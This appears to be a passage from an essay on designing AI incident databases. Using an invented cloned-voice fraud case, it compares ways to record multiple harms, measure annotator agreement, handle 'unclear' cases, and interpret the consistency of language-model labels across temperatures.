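Death statistics also show how to change a rule without creating a false trend. When the United States moved to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases in 1999, statisticians coded a large set of 1996 deaths under both the old and the new rules. They attributed about 30 per cent fewer of these deaths to influenza and pneumonia under the new rules, mainly because those rules more often treated pneumonia as the result of another illness. Analysts could multiply the old influenza and pneumonia counts by about 0.7 before comparing them with the new ones. The maintainers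 of an incident database could do the same whenever they change its codebook or labelling model.

Aviation investigators can assign several categories to one event. Under the occurrence categories developed by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team and the International Civil Aviation Organization, an engine failure followed by a loss of control gets both codes. There are also separate codes for "other" and "unknown or undetermined", which AI taxonomies sometimes merge. Boeing's annual summary of jet accidents charts fatal accidents by a single principal category because the chart needs exclusive categories, but the underlying records can keep multiple codes.

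### Six ways to record more

The designs below can be combined, and most real databases already use at least one of them.

| Design | Possible entry for the cloned-voice scam | Extra work | How to measure reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main label with secondary labels | Main: fraud. Also: impersonation, misinformation | One more field | Ordinary alpha for the main label, set-based alpha for all the labels |
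| Yes or no for every category | Fraud: yes. Impersonation: yes. Privacy violation: no | One decision per category | Alpha for each category |
| Confidence modifiers | Fraud: known. Safeguard failed: potential | One judgement per label | Alpha for the modifiers on labels that both annotators gave |
| Relevance scores | Fraud: 0.9. Impersonation: 0.8. Misinformation: 0.5 | One score per category | Alpha for numerical values |
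| Stored individual labels | Fraud: 3. Impersonation: 1. Misinformation: 1 | Several annotators per incident | Alpha, which later users can recalculate |
| Written reasons | "Investors lost money; the cloned voice was the means" | A sentence or two per label | Whether a second person picks the same label from the reason alone |

Secondary labels are the easiest addition to an existing database, because the main label and the old totals don't change. However, an empty field could mean either that no other harm occurred or that nobody looked for one. Calling the field "other harms that occurred" at least makes clear that a secondary label isn't the editor's second choice for the same harm. Editors can also record the role of each label. Sidhu and colleagues describe an OECD reporting framework that records whether an AI system was the direct cause of the harm or a contributing factor.

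If a record requires a yes or no for every category, the editor has to consider each harm, so a "no" is more informative than a blank. This design also suits the reporting laws best. But filling in a long list takes time and leads to errors. Coding 1,600 incidents against the 24 subdomains in MIT's taxonomy would take 38,400 decisions instead of 1,600. If each decision were right 98 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, all 24 would be right for only about 62 per cent of incidents (0.98²⁴). A language model can make the decisions cheaply, but people still have to check a sample of them, especially the "yes" answers for rare harms.

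Confidence modifiers such as GMF's "known" and "potential" keep a guess from looking like a fact, but they go out of date. If a court names the voice-cloning company two years later, somebody has to find and update the old record. A reader also can't tell from "potential" whether the editor lacked a fact or was unsure what the category meant. And annotators may disagree about how uncertain a case is, as Jiao and colleagues found with their flags for unconfirmed harms.

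A relevance score of 0.5 for misinformation could mean that misinformation was half of the harm, that there is a 50 per cent chance it occurred, or that half of all annotators would choose it. MIT has proposed such scores for its Incident Tracker but warns that language models' ratings can cluster in a narrow part of a scale. If a model scores nearly every category between 0.6 and 0.8, a cutoff of 0.5 would include almost every category and a cutoff of 0.85 would include almost none. Four levels, each with a written definition, would probably be more useful than a hundred undefined levels.

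Of these designs, only storing each annotator's label lets later users merge the votes differently. But the votes don't show why annotators disagreed, and if annotators had to choose one category, their votes still leave out every harm they would have put second.

Written reasons are the most flexible of these records and the hardest to count. If a team adds a category for voice cloning next year, it can search the written reasons to find old cases that belong there. But to count the reasons, somebody has to sort them into categories, which brings back the original problem. Sidhu and colleagues list the balance between categories and free text as an open question for incident data. People also sometimes think of a reason only after choosing a label, and a language model's explanation may not describe how it arrived at its answer. A second reader can check whether a reason supports the label,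 but not whether the label was chosen for that reason.

### Why a repeated answer is not a certain one

Teams that use language models can be tempted to treat repetition as a cheap measure of confidence. If a model labels the scam "fraud" in three runs out of three, the label seems secure. But how often a model repeats itself depends partly on a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into its answers. If the model gives label i a probability of pᵢ at a temperature of 1, the probability at temperature T is

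pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose that a model gives "fraud" a probability of 55 per cent and "impersonation" 45 per cent, and that its answer is a single token:

| Temperature | Chance of "fraud" | Chance that three runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 69% |
| Close to 0 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The model has the same slight preference for "fraud" in every row. Lowering the temperature only makes it show that preference more often.

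Getting the same answer repeatedly can be misleading at a temperature of 1 too. A model may return "worked as designed" every time even though none of the articles mentions a safeguard, and more runs can't supply the missing fact. MIT was therefore right to report its models' self-consistency separately from their agreement with people. A database should likewise store "same answer in three of three runs" in a separate field rather than as a confidence rating.

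### The cloned-voice record, completed

A combined design for the invented incident could keep the old menu of harms, so that its totals remain comparable, and add a status for each harm. The editor would enter "yes" or "no" if the sources and codebook settle the question, and otherwise "unclear" with the reason for the doubt. Five annotators would tick every harm they think occurred, then choose the main one.

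| Harm | Status | Ticked by | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Yes | 5 of 5 | Forty people paid into a platform that disappeared |
| Impersonation | Yes | 5 of 5 | The minister denied making the recording, and forensic analysts found a cloned voice |
| Misinformation | Yes | 4 of 5 | The message falsely promised a treasury guarantee |
| Privacy violation | Unclear: definition | 2 of 5 | The codebook has no rule on copying a public figure's voice |
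| Other | No | 0 of 5 | No further harm reported |

The rest of the record is short:

| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Main harm | Fraud |
| Votes for main harm | Fraud 3, impersonation 1, misinformation 1 |
| System behaviour | Unclear: missing fact (no source identifies the system or its safeguards) |
| Serious incident under the EU AI Act | Unclear: missing fact (nobody knows whether the system was high-risk) |
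| Review when | A court, company or journalist identifies the system |
| Coded by | Five people, codebook version 2 |

In a table of main harms, this incident adds one to fraud and nothing to any other category, exactly as the original record did. In a table of harms involved, it adds one each to fraud, impersonation and misinformation, and either zero or one to privacy violation. A hundred records of this kind might give the following counts:

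| Harm | Main harm | Yes | Unclear | Range for incidents involving this harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 45 | 52 | 3 | 52–55 |
| Impersonation | 15 | 38 | 4 | 38–42 |
| Misinformation | 22 | 35 | 10 | 35–45 |
| Privacy violation | 12 | 20 | 9 | 20–29 |
| Other | 6 | 8 | 2 | 8–10 |
| Sum | 100 | 153 | 28 | – |

The first column of numbers adds up to 100 and can be used unchanged in an annual report. In the last column, the lower figure includes only the "yes" answers, and the upper figure also includes the unclear ones. Impersonation was the main harm in only 15 incidents but was involved in at least 38.

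Knowing why cases are unclear can narrow a range further. Suppose that seven of the nine unclear privacy cases depend on whether copying a voice violates privacy, and the other two need more evidence. The team can settle the seven by writing one rule. If it decides that copying a voice doesn't violate privacy, the total will be between 20 and 22. If it decides that it does, the total will be between 27 and 29. Neither decision can produce 25, which somebody might pick as a compromise from the middle of the range.

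The range "20 to 29" covers only cases that somebody marked as unclear. It doesn't allow for wrong "yes" and "no" answers, or for incidents that no newspaper reported. A reader could easily mistake it for a statistical confidence interval, so the team should label it "range from unresolved cases". They should estimate coding errors separately, using a sample that other people have checked.

### Cost, privacy and the misuse of "unclear"

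Most database teams lack the resources to have five annotators read every incident, which would take 8,000 readings for 1,600 incidents. Instead, one editor could complete the yes-or-no fields for every incident, and four more people could read a random tenth of them. That takes 2,240 readings, 40 per cent more than a single reading of each incident. The sample shows which categories cause disagreement, but 160 incidents may include only two or three examples of a rare harm, so the team should deliberately add more examples of rare harms.

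Annotators may reasonably object to having their individual labels published. If a project has only three experts, colleagues can probably guess who "Expert C" is. The risk is greater if the labels concern politics or religion, or if the file also includes each person's age and nationality. Publishing only the number of votes for each category protects annotators better, but users can't tell whether the same person always casts the dissenting vote. A database can publish the vote counts and give researchers each annotator's labels under a confidentiality agreement.

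"Unclear" is also an easy way to avoid a decision. An overworked editor can use it to finish a record quickly, and a company that reports on itself may prefer it to an embarrassing "yes". Requiring a specific reason makes this harder, because others can check a claim such as "no source identifies the system". Under the AI Act's deadlines, a provider that has reason to think its system caused a serious incident may submit an incomplete first report if it still has doubts about the details, but it may not report late. An incident database could similarly count every unclear case in the upper end of its published range, so that a company could not remove a harm from the figures by calling it uncertain.
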